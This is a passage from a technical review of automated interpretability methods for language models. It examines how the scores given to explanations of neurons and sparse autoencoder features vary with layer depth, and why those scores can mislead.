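The result was simpler for BERT, an older language model. *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) explained 1,500 factors in BERT, which are learned directions, like sparse autoencoder features, rather than neurons.

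The method, SASC (Summarize and Score), finds the short word sequences to which a factor responds most strongly and has a language model summarise them into an explanation. The language model then writes new texts that fit the explanation. The score is how much higher the factor's average response is to those texts than to unrelated text, measured in standard deviations.

SASC explanations scored 1.6 on average, compared with 1.0 for explanations written by people, and they scored higher in 61% of cases. The scores decreased with depth across BERT's 13 layers, a count that presumably includes the input vectors.

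Two features of the method could exaggerate or hide a change with depth. The summaries are based on short word sequences, so a factor that depends on a lot of context would be hard to explain even if its meaning were simple. If such factors are more common in later layers, as similar neurons are in the Neuron to Graph test, scores would fall for that reason alone. The score also doesn't measure whether an explanation is too narrow. If a factor responds to all sports but the explanation mentions only tennis, texts about tennis will still produce a strong response.

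### Explainers from 2026

Liu and colleagues give the most useful recent figures, because they ran the same method on neurons from three newer models. The method, NeuronScope, splits GPT-4o's first explanation into separate meanings, groups similar ones, and rewrites each group's explanation up to five times to raise its simulation score. The table shows the final average scores, with the layer in brackets.

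| Model | First layer tested | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | 0.51 (5) | 0.39 (10) | 0.52 (20) | 0.41 (31) |
| Gemma-2-2B (26 layers) | 0.66 (5) | 0.62 (9) | 0.62 (18) | 0.55 (25) |
| Qwen3-4B (36 layers) | 0.59 (5) | 0.57 (9) | 0.56 (18) | 0.57 (25) |

Each figure is an average over 200 neurons. If the standard deviation across neurons is 0.3, a difference of less than about 0.06 between two layers could plausibly be due to chance. By that standard, Gemma's scores decline from the first layer tested to the last, Qwen's are flat, and Llama's fall, recover and fall again. The figures for Qwen stop at layer 25, about 70% of the way through the model, so they don't cover any change near its output.

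The rewriting also affects the slope. In Gemma, scores fell by 0.15 between layers 5 and 25 before rewriting and by 0.11 after it.

Llama's low point at layer 10 and its recovery by layer 20 match the earlier Transluce curve. The two results are only partly independent, because Liu and colleagues took texts from the same two sources and also used a trained simulator based on Llama. The low score at layer 31 fits less well with a general rise after layer 11. The choice of neurons may be one reason. Liu and colleagues took the 200 neurons that were active most often in each layer, or 1.4% of a layer in Llama. Neurons that are active all the time may have less specific meanings, and in a layer with two peaks they could come mostly from the lower one.

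The other recent results concern sparse autoencoder features. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe a feature from its direction, without any example texts. During training, they favoured explanations that another model could use to write texts that activate the feature. They tested it at five depths of Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers. The input score measures how well an explanation captures the inputs that activate the feature. It was highest at layer 12, dropped at layer 20, then recovered and stayed above 80% at layers 29 and 37. A separate score for the feature's effect on the model's output kept falling towards the final layers.

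*From Input to Output* (September 2026) describes an agent that tests and revises its explanations of features over several rounds. The paper's two measures of how well an explanation matches the inputs that activate the feature were both highest at layer 0, at 0.96.

### What could make the curves differ

The studies differ in almost everything that could affect a score.

| Study | Model | What it explains | Basis of the score | Change with depth |
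|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | all neurons | correlation, GPT-4 as simulator | falls |
| Choi and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | all neurons, in two directions | correlation, trained simulator | falls to layer 11, then rises |
| Singh and colleagues | BERT | learned factors | response to texts written from the explanation | falls |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama, Gemma, Qwen | the most often active neurons | correlation, trained simulator | differs by model |
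| He and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | autoencoder features | match with activating inputs | peaks early, drops midway, recovers |

The average scores can't be compared across studies. OpenAI found that larger models score worse, but Llama, with about five times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL, has an average score about four times as high. Using the untrained simulator instead of the trained one halves the gap in scores.

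The shapes of the score-by-layer curves are more informative. Choi and colleagues found the same shape with all three explainers they used on one model, although two of the explainers had learned from the third. When Liu and colleagues applied a single method to three models, each model had a different shape. These results suggest that the shape depends more on the model than on the explainer. Llama differs from GPT-2 XL in its activation function, its training text and its training as a chatbot, and no study has varied these one at a time while measuring scores by layer.

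Part of the rise in Llama could still come from the scoring. Half of the test excerpts in OpenAI's mixture are random, compared with only a fifth in Transluce's, so Transluce's scoring penalizes overly broad explanations less. In the Neuron to Graph test, precision fell about twice as much with depth as recall did. If explanations of neurons in Llama's later layers also err mainly by being too broad, the Transluce scores would hide much of the decline. Choi and colleagues concluded from early use of their explanations that a measure based on precision is needed.

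Choosing the best of 25 explanations may also help some layers more than others. It helps most with neurons like the "ab" neuron, where most candidates fail and one succeeds. If such neurons are common near the output, the last layers would score much lower with a single explanation per neuron, as in OpenAI's main results.

The trained simulator began as a copy of the model whose neurons it predicts, so it may contain similar neurons and be able to use them. This could be easier for some layers than for others. Scoring a few hundred neurons per layer with an unrelated simulator would test this. Choi and colleagues scored only 100 neurons with an untrained simulator, which was also a Llama model.

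## How often is a high-scoring explanation wrong?

Bills and colleagues called GPT-4's explanations imperfect when they published them, and most had low simulation scores. Huang and colleagues audited the few with high scores in 2023 and found frequent errors. About a third of the firings that these explanations predicted did not occur, and the explanations failed to predict half of the firings in the test.

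### The audit of 300 neurons

Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons, or 0.6% of the total, whose explanations scored at least 0.8. (OpenAI had counted just over 1,000.) They drew 300 of these neurons at random and tested each one on GPT-3.5's list of examples that fit the explanation, to catch false positives, and on words that make the neuron fire, to catch misses.

The paper prints a sample prompt from the test for misses. The explanation is "color-related words", and GPT-3.5 had to pick the colours from a list of 20 words. It picked five. The other 15 included "north", "san" and "grandchildren", and all 15 are misses if the neuron fires on the whole list, as the procedure implies.

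Any activation above zero counted as firing. The explanations had a precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.56. When the researchers paired explanations with random neurons, F1 was 0, so the explanations contain information about their neurons.

The recall of 0.50 depends on how many sentences the second set contributes, so it is not an estimate of how much of a neuron's firing in ordinary text the explanation covers. The paper describes the F1 of 0.56 as a mean, but the same value results from calculating F1 from the average precision and average recall. The average of individual neurons' F1 scores is normally lower than that, so 0.56 may slightly overstate the quality of the explanations.

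A second test makes it less likely that the poor result is due to the low threshold of zero, which a neuron can slightly exceed on many unrelated words. Huang and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from a neuron's activation whether a phrase fits the explanation. With a single neuron, this amounts to choosing a better threshold than zero. They also gave the probe the activations of several neurons at once, chosen either at random or because their explanations were similar.

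| Neurons | F1, random neurons | F1, neurons with a matching explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1, firing above zero | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| 1, with probe | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| 2, with probe | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| 4, with probe | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| 16, with probe | 0.69 | 0.73 |

Raising the cut-off removes weak activations, but it increased F1 by only 0.04, so most misses were not weak activations. In the last row, 16 random neurons predict the concept almost as well as 16 neurons whose explanations mention it.

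The audit doesn't report precision or recall by layer. Its sample probably comes mostly from early layers, since Lee and colleagues found most of the 1,000 top-scoring neurons in the first few of the 48 layers. The error rates therefore mainly describe the early layers, where GPT-4's explanations did best, and are weak evidence about later ones.

### What the errors look like

Many false positives are close relatives of words on which the neuron does fire.

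| Explanation | The neuron fires in | The neuron is silent in |
|---|---|---|
| days of the week | "every Wednesday evening" | "Thursday is usually reserved" |
| years, specifically four-digit years | "in Cuba in 1959" | "re-entry in 2003" |
| the word "most" and words related to comparison | "for most people" | "the most talented artist" |
| color-related words | "shades of violet and pink" | "shades of magenta" |

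The first neuron also fires on "Google" and "Facebook" when they follow "on", and the weekdays it misses don't follow "on". It seems to respond partly to words that follow "on", which would include most mentions of a weekday. But it also fires on "every Wednesday", so "a name after *on*" would also be an incomplete explanation.

Other explanations describe only one end of the scale that a neuron responds to. GPT-4 described one neuron as responding to "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one adjective, such as a "negligible" and a "drastic" impact on the economy, and the neuron activated about as strongly for large changes as for small ones. Of 100 explanations with misses that they inspected by hand, at least six had this fault. In most of the rest, the neuron fired on a coherent group of inputs unrelated to the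 explanation, as one would expect of a polysemantic neuron.

Explanations about the form of a word, such as its spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the others. The overall precision was 0.64, so if each explanation counts equally, only about one in eight was about form.

### How a wrong explanation gets a perfect score

A wrong explanation can score well, as with the neuron that fires only on "2000" but is explained as "the years 2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", then in 99.5% of tests none of the five random excerpts contains it, and Huang and colleagues point out that the explanation can then get a perfect score.

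Even an unlucky draw would do little damage. Suppose each top-activating excerpt contains "2000" once, and the simulator predicts the same activation for both years. If *k* of the random excerpts contain "2001" once, the correlation is approximately

score ≈ √(5 / (5 + *k*))

| Random excerpts with "2001" | Chance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.5% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.91 |
| 2 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.85 |
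| 3 | 1 in 100 million | 0.79 |

The explanation would drop out of the group that Huang and colleagues audited only if at least three of the five random excerpts mentioned "2001". Selecting for a score of 0.8 therefore excludes almost no errors of this kind.

The top-activating excerpts are more likely to expose the error than the random ones. A text about the year 2000 is more likely than most to mention 2001, and if each of the five top-activating excerpts mentioned it once, the score would be 0.71. The error is hardest to detect when the wrongly included words appear in different kinds of text from the right ones, as the two senses of "bank" (lenders and riversides) do.

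EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, makes a similar criticism using the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word *stop*" is too broad, but a simulator that predicts firing on every "stop" can still get a high correlation. The group concludes that simulation scoring is biased towards recall.

Tests by Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that the size of the problem varies. When they doubled the number of labels for real units by adding wrong ones, the correlation on a mix of top-activating and random inputs fell for only about half of the units in four settings, which is no better than chance. In two other settings, it fell for more than 93% of units. On random inputs alone, it fell for at least 99% of units in all six settings.

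### Whether a higher score means fewer errors

Among the 300 neurons, the correlation between simulation score and F1 was −0.1. Every neuron in the sample had a simulation score between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range weakens any correlation, so this result does not show that the score is worthless.

The effect can be large. If the relationship is linear with even scatter, a correlation of *r* over all neurons shrinks in the selected group to

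*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

where *u* is the standard deviation of the scores in the group divided by their standard deviation over all neurons. Suppose these are 0.04 and 0.2, so that *u* is 0.2. A correlation of 0.6 over all neurons would then shrink to 0.15.

The restriction can weaken a positive correlation but can't make it negative. With 300 neurons, the margin of error is about 0.11, so −0.1 is barely distinguishable from zero, though it is lower than the 0.15 in this example. Luck may have contributed, since each score is based on only ten excerpts and some neurons will have passed 0.8 because their excerpts happened to suit the explanation.

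So among explanations that score above 0.8, a higher score is no reason to expect fewer errors. The audit tested no explanations below 0.8, so it can't show whether those that score 0.9 are better than those that score 0.2.

### When the wording doesn't settle what counts as an error

Some explanations are too vague to have a definite precision. Huang and colleagues point out that many have the form "a general concept, specifically a narrower one", such as "references to geographical locations, particularly related to Shanghai". Suppose the neuron fires only on references to Shanghai. Precision is 1 if GPT-3.5 lists 20 phrases about Shanghai, but 0.1 if it lists 20 places, two of them in Shanghai. Both lists are based on reasonable readings of the explanation, and studying the neuron can't settle which reading is correct.

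The common phrase "related to" causes the same problem. For example, the explanation "words or parts of words related to the prefix 'an'" could mean any word beginning with "an", or English negative prefixes, including "un" and "non".

A broad concept has more borderline cases than an exact word, so the measured precision of its explanation depends more on how the explanation is interpreted. In a test that asks a model to list examples, a loose interpretation adds borderline phrases, and each one that doesn't activate the neuron lowers precision. This would make explanations of broad concepts look worse than explanations of single words, even if both were equally good. The gap in precision between explanations about form (0.78) and the rest (0.62) is consistent with this bias, though explanations about form may also be right more often. If later layers contain more neurons for broad concepts,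 the same bias would exaggerate any fall in precision with depth.

Huang and colleagues reduced the problem by removing ambiguous sentences from their test. But those sentences include many of the cases in which a vague explanation could go wrong, so removing them probably raises precision most for the vaguest explanations. Their preferred solution is to write explanations in a formal language, such as a programming language. Neuron to Graph's patterns are formal in this sense, but they can't express most broad concepts.

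### FADE's four measures

A single score can't show whether an explanation is vague, too broad or incomplete. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses four measures to tell these faults apart. A language model (GPT-4o-mini in most experiments) writes texts that fit the explanation and rates how clearly ordinary sentences express the concept it describes.

| Measure | Question | What a low value indicates |
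|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Do texts written from the explanation activate the neuron more than ordinary sentences do? | The explanation is wrong, or not precise enough to produce activating text |
| Responsiveness | Do ordinary sentences that express the concept activate the neuron more than those that don't? | The neuron responds to the concept weakly or only in some of its uses |
| Purity | Do the sentences with the strongest activations express the concept? | The neuron also responds to other things |
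| Faithfulness | Does changing the activation make the model write more about the concept? | The neuron has little power to make the model write about the concept |

Faithfulness here has a narrower sense than usual, since it covers only the effect on the output. The other three measures concern the input.

Clarity and responsiveness are both calculated as

|2 × AUROC − 1|

which is 0 when the activations don't separate the two kinds of text at all and 1 when they separate them perfectly. Purity is the average precision, which summarises precision over all possible thresholds. However, Puri and colleagues treat the neuron as a detector of the concept, so their "precision" is the share of strong activations that the explanation covers, which Huang and colleagues call recall.

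Two hypothetical faults show why several measures are useful. If an explanation is too broad and the neuron does not fire on half of the texts written from it, clarity falls to about 0.5. If the explanation is correct but the neuron fires as often and as strongly on something unrelated, clarity stays close to 1 because every text written from the explanation still activates the neuron. Purity falls to about 0.5 because half of the strongest activations are unrelated to the explanation.

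In one real case, an explainer gave the description "belt" to a unit that responds to having something "under someone's belt". The description scored high on responsiveness and purity but low on clarity, because new texts about belts did not activate the unit. As in the audit by Huang and colleagues, writing new examples revealed an error that did not show up in a selection of ordinary text.

### High scores with low purity

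Puri and colleagues applied these measures to Transluce's explanations for 1,000 random neurons in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. The 10% of explanations with the highest simulation scores had only slightly higher clarity and responsiveness than the whole sample, and lower purity.

Transluce's explanation of neuron 5183, for example, describes names such as "Bryson" and "Brianna" and has a simulation score of 0.77. Such names do activate the neuron, so clarity and responsiveness are good. But the neuron also responds to the word "is" in certain contexts and to some patterns in code, and purity is close to zero.

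Puri and colleagues' own explanation of this neuron, which mentions only the word "is", has lower clarity and responsiveness but much higher purity. They consider it the more accurate of the two. Its purity may be higher partly because the word is so common. If 30% of the rated sentences express a concept, a neuron that responds at random gets a purity of about 0.3, but for a rare name it would get almost zero.

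Across the sample, their explanations again had slightly lower clarity than Transluce's but much higher responsiveness and purity. The comparison favours their method because they had used FADE to improve their prompts and took the texts for writing and testing explanations from the same collection. They also chose test sentences by the size of the activation, ignoring its sign, while each Transluce explanation covers only positive or only negative activations, which may have further lowered Transluce's purity scores.

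Choi and colleagues at Transluce found faults of both kinds when they used their explanations to study and steer Llama. They called for "a precision-based scoring metric", because steering requires knowing which related contexts a neuron is not relevant to. Their test included five random texts to penalize broad explanations, but the "2001" calculation suggests that five are far too few. They also found that some neurons labelled as about the Bible were active on texts with no biblical content. Those are misses, so a score based on precision alone would not detect them.

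FADE's ratings also show roughly how common borderline cases are. In a comparison using explanations of autoencoder features, GPT-4o rated 19,716 sentences as clearly expressing the concept and 24,766 as partly expressing it. GPT-4o-mini agreed with 79% of the first group of ratings but only 45% of the second. FADE leaves out the partial cases, so its results describe how well explanations do when it is fairly clear what they predict.

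### FADE scores at four depths

Puri and colleagues also measured neurons at four depths of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, using explanations that they had generated themselves.

| Measure | Layer 3 | Layer 12 | Layer 20 | Layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Responsiveness | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Purity | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Faithfulness | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.011 | 0.025 |

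The three input measures are lowest at layer 12 and recover by layer 20. Clarity and purity are almost the same at layer 25 as at layer 3, so explanations get worse towards the middle of this model rather than steadily with depth. Puri and colleagues inspected 50 units from layer 12 by hand and found them highly polysemantic. Layer 20 may score highest partly because they had tuned the prompts on that layer.

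Liu and colleagues found a gradual decline in the same model, but they tested only layers 5, 9, 18 and 25, so they would have missed a dip around layer 12. They also chose the neurons that were active most often. The FADE results look more like Transluce's curve for Llama, which is lowest at layer 11. Golimblevskaia and colleagues studied the features of transcoders, which are small networks trained to imitate a feed-forward block. They report a similar drop in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama, but not in those of GPT-2.

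## Why do scores fall with depth, and what raises them?

Explanation scores fall with depth in GPT-2 XL and in the small model that Foote and colleagues tested, while in Llama and Gemma they tend to be lowest before or near the middle. These patterns have four plausible causes. The explainer may get too few examples, or examples that are too similar. The form of the explanation may not suit what a layer's neurons respond to. The neurons may be polysemantic. Finally, the scoring method may give some layers higher scores for reasons unrelated to explanation quality.

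Each cause suggests a remedy, but the remedy's effect is evidence about why layers differ only if it raises scores more in the low-scoring layers than in the others. Few studies report a remedy's effect on each layer, so such evidence is scarce.

### Too few examples, or examples that are too alike

If later neurons fire on a wider variety of inputs, a fixed number of examples covers less of what they respond to. Suppose a neuron responds to *m* kinds of input, and each of *n* examples is equally likely to show any of them. The expected share of kinds that appear at least once is

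1 − (1 − 1/*m*)ⁿ

OpenAI gave its explainer five excerpts per neuron. If a neuron responds to two equally common kinds of input, five random excerpts will include 97% of those kinds on average, but if it responds to ten, they will include only 41%. With 20 excerpts, the averages are almost 100% and 88%. Extra examples should therefore help much more with neurons that respond to many kinds of input than with those that respond to few. Top-activating examples cover fewer kinds than these percentages suggest, because the kinds that activate the neuron most strongly fill most of the places.

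One remedy is to write explanations from weaker activations as well as the strongest ones. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) tried this on sparse autoencoder features in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. Explanations written from only the top examples were specific and accurate for those examples but missed other texts that activated the feature. Using a broader sample produced explanations that covered more of these texts, but they sometimes fit the strongest examples less well and could be too broad to mean much.

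Broader sampling reduces misses but risks more false positives. In the Neuron to Graph test, precision fell more with depth than recall did, so broader sampling would mainly address the smaller decline, the one in recall.

In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) tested how low in the activation range texts can be sampled. PRISM takes 1,000 texts with a high average activation, sorts them into five groups of similar texts, and has Gemini 1.5 Pro describe each group. To score a description, Gemini writes ten texts that fit it. The score is the AUROC for distinguishing these texts from unrelated ones by the neuron's average activation.

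In GPT-2 XL, the best of a neuron's five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, whether Gemini wrote them from texts in the top 1% of activations or in the top quarter. When the texts came from one of the lower three quarters, the average was between 0.69 and 0.74. Descriptions borrowed from other neurons reached 0.65, so Gemini found little to describe in weak activations alone. Widening the range from the top 1% to the top quarter didn't lower the score, but it may have barely changed which texts Gemini saw, because Gemini still saw only the 20 most active texts in each group.

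*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence that showing more examples helps. It compares two common ways of having GPT-4o-mini describe autoencoder features in a sentence. One shows the model five top-activating examples with a number after each token, and the other shows it 20 examples with the activating tokens marked. The second way raised clarity, which measures whether texts written from the description activate the feature, by 0.20 to 0.25. Part of the gain may come from the format, which Lee and colleagues found to matter for a small explainer. The figures are averages over all layers, so they don't show whether later layers gained more.

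Examples can be too short as well as too few. Paulo and colleagues gave their explainer 32-token excerpts, and they acknowledge that this length makes complex patterns harder to identify. Short excerpts should lower scores most in later layers, because neurons there need more preceding text on average. The layer 4 neuron that fires on "category: reptiles" only after an earlier "idae" would look like a plain detector of "category: reptiles" in any excerpt that starts after "idae". Adding more such excerpts would not reveal the condition.

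Revising an explanation against counterexamples shows the explainer where the explanation is wrong, which choosing examples well doesn't do. If the draft explanation of the riverside neuron is "the word *bank*", the explainer can write "The robbers fled from the bank", run the model, find that the neuron doesn't activate, and narrow the explanation. Such revision can remove false positives, while extra top-activating examples can't.

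Better evidence narrows the gap between layers but doesn't close it. Liu and colleagues' rewriting step removed only about a quarter of the decline in scores with depth in Gemma-2-2B, and the self-revising agent in *From Input to Output* still matched the activating inputs best at layer 0.

### An explanation in the wrong form for the layer

A list of exact tokens suits a neuron that responds to "title", "Title" and "titles", but not one that responds to the topic of television. If this mismatch causes the decline, the layer with the best scores should depend on the form of the explanation. A method that can name only broad concepts should do worst near the input, which is the reverse of the Neuron to Graph result.

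Image models show this reversal. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) scored explanations of neurons in ResNet18, a network that classifies photographs. The team generated pictures from each explanation with a text-to-image model and checked whether the neuron responded more strongly to these than to ordinary photographs. For the output units, which have known labels, the correct label scored an AUROC of 0.98 and a random label 0.47, where 0.5 is chance.

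The researchers then applied four explanation methods to 50 neurons in each of five layers, including the output layer. Scores generally rose towards the output for all four methods, though less markedly in AUROC than in the size of the activation difference.

One possible reason is the methods' vocabularies. Early neurons in an image model respond to simple visual properties, but the INVERT method can choose only from the image collection's labels, which mostly name objects. CLIP-Dissect chooses from those labels and 20,000 common English words. INVERT and CLIP-Dissect both scored fairly high in every layer, while MILAN and FALCON, which typically name high-level concepts, stayed close to chance.

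The scoring may contribute to the low scores, because some of MILAN's explanations, such as "white areas", are hard for a text-to-image model to draw. Kopf and colleagues also suggest that simple visual patterns are hard to put into words. Either way, the result shows that neurons don't always become harder to explain with depth. An image model starts from pixels and ends with nameable objects, while the tokens that enter a language model already have names.

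For language models, the obvious remedy is a form that can express both exact tokens and broad concepts. Boggust and colleagues designed one, called semantic regexes. Its patterns have three kinds of building block:

- an exact string, such as "color";
- a word in all its forms, such as "color", "colors" and "coloring";
- a category, such as the names of colours.

A pattern can put these in sequence, offer alternatives, make one optional, or restrict them to a context. It can therefore describe the riverside neuron as responding to the exact word *bank* in the context of rivers, which Neuron to Graph could only approximate by listing nearby tokens. But a simple program can no longer run the pattern, because a person or another language model has to judge whether the text is about rivers.

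Boggust and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write patterns for 1,000 autoencoder features in each layer of GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. With depth, the patterns had more components, fewer of them consisted of a single block, and categories became more common. One would expect this if exact tokens suit early layers best. But a long pattern doesn't always mean an abstract feature. One pattern in the paper matches either clothing or the name "Ernest", and it has two components because the feature is polysemantic.

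The table shows whether the flexible form scores better on two of FADE's measures, clarity and purity, which behave roughly like precision and recall. The two Gemma rows differ in how many features the autoencoder has per layer.

| Features | Measure | Sentence, 5 examples | Sentence, 20 examples | Pattern, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Clarity | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2 Small | Purity | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
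| Gemma-2-2B, 16,000 | Clarity | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 16,000 | Purity | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 65,000 | Clarity | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 65,000 | Purity | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

Patterns are as clear as sentences, but their purity is 0.12 to 0.19 lower than that of the better sentences, so Boggust and colleagues' conclusion that the two are on a par holds only for clarity. Each figure is based on at least 1,200 features, so chance can't explain a gap this large. The smaller number of examples can't fully explain it either, since sentences written from only five examples also have higher purity than the patterns.

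Patterns probably have lower purity than sentences because they are too terse. Their median length is 41 characters, compared with 139 for the longer sentences. GPT-4o-mini is given only a short description of the pattern language and sometimes misreads it, which could also lower purity. But the gap hardly changed when the researchers used the stronger GPT-4o on 520 features from GPT-2 Small, where purity was 0.74 for patterns and 0.86 for sentences.

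People had less trouble with patterns than with sentences. In one study, 24 AI specialists wrote three phrases that should activate a feature and one that nearly fits but shouldn't. For nine of 12 features, patterns helped them tell the two kinds of phrase apart at least as well as sentences did. A sentence can suggest conditions that the feature doesn't have. One feature fires on variants of "expected to", but its sentence description also mentioned anticipation, so a participant wrongly concluded that the feature would ignore the phrase in text that didn't express anticipation.

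The averages in the table combine all layers, so they don't show whether scores fall less with depth under a flexible form. Testing this would require scores for both forms on the same features at each layer.

Near the output, even a flexible description of the input may be the wrong kind of explanation. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in layer 32 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words about reputation. No simple description fits the texts that activate it. A language model using the feature's explanation to pick out those texts gets a detection score of 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5. If such features become more common with depth, scores based on inputs will fall even though the features' effects can be described briefly.

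### Neurons that respond to several unrelated things

A one-sentence explanation of a polysemantic neuron must either omit some of the inputs the neuron responds to or be vague enough to cover them all. But polysemantic neurons can explain why scores differ between layers only if they are more common, or respond to more things, in the layers with the lowest scores.

The evidence is mixed on whether scores fall with depth because deeper neurons are more polysemantic, meaning that they respond to more unrelated features. Puri and colleagues found that the units they inspected in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B were highly polysemantic, and that layer had the lowest scores of the four they tested. In the Pythia models, however, Gurnee and colleagues found that features shared neurons most in the first quarter of the layers.

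PRISM automatically measures the average similarity between its five descriptions of a neuron or feature. If all five mention units of time, for example, that suggests the neuron or feature responds to one thing. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* reports this measure at three depths in four models, using neurons in two models and autoencoder features in the other two, and finds no consistent trend with depth. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the five descriptions of a neuron were often about as different as descriptions of unrelated neurons, which could mean that the neurons are very polysemantic or that the descriptions are poor.

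The method's main purpose is to raise scores by describing each meaning separately. In GPT-2 XL, the best of five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.64 for OpenAI's single explanations. But the best of five attempts has an advantage even when all five are worthless, as a test with shuffled descriptions shows:

| GPT-2 XL, AUROC | The neuron's own descriptions | Descriptions of other neurons |
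|---|---|---|
| Best of five | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Average of five | 0.65 | 0.52 |

A fair comparison subtracts the chance score from each result. The best of five explanations scores 0.20 above its chance level of 0.65, and OpenAI's single explanation scores 0.12 above the 0.52 that a random description gets. This correction reduces the best of five's advantage from 0.21 to 0.08.

If a neuron has five real meanings, it should respond to texts written from each of its five descriptions. In GPT-2 XL, the best description scores 0.85 and all five average 0.65, so the other four average 0.60, compared with 0.49 for shuffled descriptions. These four contain some information, though much less than the best one. In Llama, the best scores 0.71 and all five average 0.52, so the other four average 0.47, which is no better than guessing.

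The test also can't measure the main benefit of several descriptions, which is better coverage. It only checks whether texts that fit a description activate the neuron. Measuring coverage would require recall, the share of texts activating the neuron that fit at least one of the five descriptions.

The scores peaked at the middle depth in most of the models and rose towards the later depth in Llama, so they don't repeat the steady decline that OpenAI found either. With only 20 neurons or features per layer, though, the margin of error on each average in GPT-2 XL is roughly 0.11.

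The other remedy is to explain directions, which are weighted combinations of many neurons, instead of single neurons. If concepts share neurons, a direction may correspond to one concept even when no single neuron does. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI searched for such directions in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL by repeatedly explaining a direction and then adjusting it to fit the explanation better. The directions they found had an average simulation score of 0.718, while the layer's neurons averaged 0.147.

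The gap shows that layer 10 contains directions that are easy to explain. However, the search selected directions for their high scores, so they aren't typical of the layer, and GPT-2 XL may not use them in its own computation. Results from one layer also can't show whether such directions become rarer with depth.

Sparse autoencoders find directions without using explanation scores. Paulo and colleagues conclude that autoencoder features are much easier to explain than neurons, even when the comparison includes only the most active neurons at each token. But the Gemma and Llama results show that scores for autoencoder and transcoder features can also drop in the middle layers.

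Detection scores also vary within a layer among eight example features from Paulo and colleagues, who chose them because they were active in one sentence, not for their scores. The three features from layer 0 score 0.68, 0.70 and 0.88, the two from layer 5 score 0.90 and 0.95, and the one from layer 40 scores 0.63. Eight features can't establish a trend, but the two lower-scoring features in layer 0 have explanations as vague as any from later layers, including one that lists people, places, ideas and concepts.

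PRISM's test ranked neurons and features in the opposite order. The best descriptions of autoencoder features scored only 0.57 in GPT-2 Small and 0.54 in Gemma. The scoring formula may be partly responsible. As printed in the paper, it counts a tie between the feature's activations on the two texts as zero, whereas the usual AUROC counts it as half. A sparse feature is zero on most tokens, so it may often be zero on both texts. This would explain why the average description in Gemma scored 0.43, which is below chance.

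Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined hundreds of autoencoders and found that the features contributing most to a layer's activity were harder to explain than the rest and more often near-duplicates of other features. This is another reason to doubt that autoencoder features are clean replacements for neurons. Ordinary averages hide the problem because they count every feature equally. The ten features that fire most often contribute a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and over 30% in some autoencoders. In an autoencoder with 16,000 features, those ten get only 0.06% of the weight in an ordinary average.

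Making an autoencoder sparser doesn't necessarily improve the explanations of its features. Zhang and Wang compared 18 types of autoencoder on GPT-2 Small, and in 17 of them, autoencoders that used fewer features at a time tended to concentrate more of the activation in a few dominant ones. They leave open whether extra sparsity splits concepts more finely or mainly suppresses the weaker features. A layer's features can therefore have a good average score even when the most important ones are poorly explained.

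Polysemanticity is a good explanation for low scores in general but a weaker one for the differences between layers, because units designed to be less polysemantic still score worse at some depths, including the middle layers where neurons also score worse.

### A fall that comes from the scoring

Scores could also change with depth even if the explanations are equally good at every depth. Precision, for example, varies with how often a neuron fires. One way to check for this is to run the whole procedure on an untrained model.

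In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the trained weights of Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the layers' output vectors and had a large Llama model explain 100 features from each autoencoder. The same Llama model used each explanation to decide whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activate the feature. The score is the AUROC of these decisions.

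In many settings, the features of random models scored about as well as those of trained ones, though the gap was wider in the smallest models. Scores fell with depth in both the trained and random versions of the models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, but showed no overall fall in either version of the 1-billion-parameter model.

A random model can be explainable because each token still has its own vector, which is the same every time the token occurs. In a random version of the largest model, a feature in layer 20 (of 32) fires on the fragment "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". An autoencoder can find such a feature even though the model has learned nothing about those names. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, scores dropped to near chance.

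Scores also fall with depth in random models. A likely reason is that each layer mixes more of the surrounding text into a token's vector, which makes the token harder to recognise. More abstract concepts can't explain this fall, since random models have none. The mixing happens even without training, so it could lower scores in later layers of a trained model too.

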